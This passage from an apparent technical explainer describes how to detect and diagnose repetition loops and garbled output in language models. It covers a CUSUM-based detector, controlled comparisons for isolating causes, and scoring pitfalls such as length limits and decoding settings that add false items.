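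3. The program subtracts a reference value r, the average for responses that don't loop, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

   Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r).

4. It raises an alarm when the total has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row. The researchers set the threshold as a multiple of the highest total they had seen in a separate set of normal responses.

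Here is a made-up example with r = −1, a threshold of 5 and a requirement of two sentences in a row.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

The positive score at sentence 3 isn't enough to raise the alarm. The sustained rise from sentence 5 takes the total past the threshold at sentence 6, and the alarm follows at sentence 7.

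Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight reasoning models solving LoopBench tasks under greedy decoding. It predicted 64 to 76 per cent of the loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the repetition began, and raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of the responses that didn't loop. When one sentence above the threshold was enough to predict a loop, it predicted 72 to 86 per cent of them, but the false alarm rate rose to 40–62 per cent.

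The test sets contained about as many looping responses as normal ones, which makes the method's alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rarer. With the 7B DeepSeek model, the program detected 74 per cent of loops and raised false alarms on 24 per cent of normal responses. If 50 of 1,000 everyday responses looped, the program would warn of 37 loops and interrupt 228 normal responses at those rates, so only about one alarm in seven would be right.

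The reference value r may add to the false alarms. If r equals the average score of normal text, the total has no tendency to fall back during normal reasoning, so it grows by chance, typically doubling when the text becomes four times as long. Textbook versions of CUSUM place r between the normal and abnormal averages so that the total usually returns to zero during normal text.

It is also not entirely clear what the program detects. Failed restarts occur on hard problems whether or not a loop follows, and a model whose output questions its earlier steps may be about to correct them. An alarm would therefore be a better reason for a response that does little harm if the alarm is wrong, such as letting a larger model take over, than for stopping the answer.

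### Controlled comparisons

A detector identifies the kind of failure but not its cause. Finding the cause requires recording the exact input, settings and model version, then changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the failure stops, this supports | If it continues, this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same weights and settings on other serving software | Faulty software | The weights, the settings or the input |
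| For a loop, raise the temperature and remove truncation | A sampling rule that sustained the loop | Strong copying, or the same mistake again |
| For token salad, switch to greedy decoding | Draws of improbable tokens | Faulty software, an odd input or a habit from training |
| Ask an answerable question of the same form | Missing or unreachable knowledge | Copying, or trouble stopping |
| Replace rare tokens or correct misspellings | The input | Another cause |
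| Let a stronger model continue from just before the loop | Errors in what the weaker model learned | The text so far, or a task with no solution |

Every comparison needs several runs, because sampling is random. If a question fails 30 per cent of the time, five runs in a row will all succeed 17 per cent of the time even if nothing has changed. Ten runs in a row will all succeed only 3 per cent of the time.

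**Serving software.** Lazaridis and colleagues report that the Gemma loops persisted when they changed the serving software, but two of eight loops recorded from the 31B model in one program did not recur in another. Anyone who had rerun only one of those two would have suspected a software fault that probably didn't exist. Changing the software can also change the order of the sampling steps without warning. At a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, a loop token with a probability of 0.85 may be the only candidate in Transformers but one of several in llama.cpp.

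If raising the temperature ends a loop, the lower temperature was keeping it going, but this doesn't explain why the loop began. The new answer still needs checking, because settings that reduce repetition can lead to more made-up claims.

One test is to replace the question with one the model can answer. The two questions should differ only in what the model has to know. Ivgi and colleagues made such pairs by swapping real artists for invented ones. For the Gemma models, the easy control was a request for the 50 US states, and the original and edited models gave a complete list in 127 of 128 attempts. If a model loops even on the easy version, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause.

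Running the tokenizer on the question shows whether an unusual string has become a single token, and asking the model to repeat that string is a quick test for a glitch token. A test for fragility in general is to change the input slightly and compare the two outputs. Xu and colleagues did this for translation using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. They required the original translation to score above 0.3 against a human one, because otherwise the test would also count sentences that the system could never translate. They counted the new output as a hallucination if it scored below 0.03 against the original translation and was not mostly a copy of the source.

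The same idea works for a classifier. If scrambling or removing most of the input leaves the label unchanged, the label probably depended on little of it.

One test is to have a stronger model continue the weaker model's text. The text has to end before the first repetition, or the stronger model may continue the repetition. The stronger model can also fail because the text it is given is already confused, as on one of the problems that Pipis and colleagues tried. Its failure therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the weaker model, which wrote that text.

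### Working through a loop

Gemma's loops in the constellation list still occurred with new software, new wording and most changes to the sampling settings, so a server fault or an unlucky phrase is unlikely. A glitch token is also unlikely, because the request contains only common words and the abbreviation IAU. The lists of chemical elements had no loops, which is evidence against length as the cause.

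The remaining explanation is that E2B could not recall some constellations and then began copying. One way to test this is to have a stronger model continue E2B's list from a point before E2B first skipped a constellation. Starting where the repetition begins would be too late, because E2B had almost reached the end of the alphabet by then and even a perfect model could not complete the list. If the 31B model, which has completed this list, continued correctly from the earlier point, that would suggest that the error lay in what E2B had learned.

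A further test would be to drop the word "alphabetically" from the prompt. If E2B then named the missing constellations, the required order had kept it from producing names it had learned. If it still omitted them, and also failed when asked about each one separately, missing knowledge would be the better explanation. Nobody has reported either result.

### Working through a salad

DeepSeek's R1 produced illegible chains of thought, but the gibberish almost disappeared when a researcher sent the same questions to R1 on another host. This ruled out the questions as the cause and made R1's training an unlikely one. It did not show what was wrong with the first host.

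Greedy decoding on the first host would narrow this down. If the text became readable, the host had probably been drawing too many improbable tokens, perhaps because it used the wrong temperature. If the text stayed illegible, the calculations themselves would be suspect. (Greedy decoding makes loops more likely in reasoning models, so the test should look at whether the words make sense, not at whether the answer ends.)

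Someone could also run an illegible chain through the healthy copy and read off the probability it assigns to each token. Only the first strange token is good evidence, because after a few of them the healthy copy would also predict nonsense. A tiny probability for that first token would mean that the fault lay with the first host or its settings, while a high one would mean that the model had learned the odd wording in training.

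### Errors in the counting

Even a correct diagnosis can be lost when researchers turn outputs into scores, most commonly because of the length limit. A model that loops or reasons for too long is cut off before it answers, and a test may then score it the same as a model that finished and gave a wrong answer.

In Chen and Wang's structured tasks, an output that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as zero items. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B reached an answer in 62 per cent of attempts and supplied 34 per cent of the requested items overall. With DRY, it reached an answer in 68 per cent of attempts and supplied 41 per cent of the items. Among attempts that reached an answer, the share of requested items it supplied rose only from 55 to 59 per cent, so about half of the apparent overall improvement came from reaching an answer more often.

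Lazaridis and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice test MMLU for a similar reason. Its short output limit cut off responses from the Gemma models, which explain before choosing an answer, so the scores would have reflected the models' style more than their knowledge.

The opposite mistake is to count every output that reaches the limit as a loop. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested models that transcribe scanned pages, some of which are very long. It counted an output as degenerate only if the output reached the limit and contained repeated stretches of text. Degeneration rates ranged from 0.2 per cent for its best models to 52 per cent for one trained version of Gemma 3. This rule avoids counting a transcription as a loop just because the page is long, but it misses loops that end before the limit.

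A low loop rate also doesn't mean good output. In the same tests, before training on sample transcriptions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL looped on 0.6 per cent of pages and scored 0.549 for accuracy. After training, it looped on 3.2 per cent and scored 0.819.

An answer may still fail to end after its loop is removed. Liquid AI's remedy trains a model to make other tokens more likely where a loop starts. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, all 181 loops that Antidoom had flagged disappeared, but 113 of the 181 answers still reached the length limit.

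The most misleading case is a setting that removes loops but adds false items, because a test that counts only loops and distinct items records it as an improvement. Chen and Wang's coverage figures credit any distinct item, correct or not, and by that measure DRY helped both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran 24 tasks with reference answers, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. On those tasks, DRY lowered Qwen's score from 31.3 to 18.6 per cent and Llama's from 31.5 to 24.8. Some of that loss may come from damaged formatting, since the score compares whole records.
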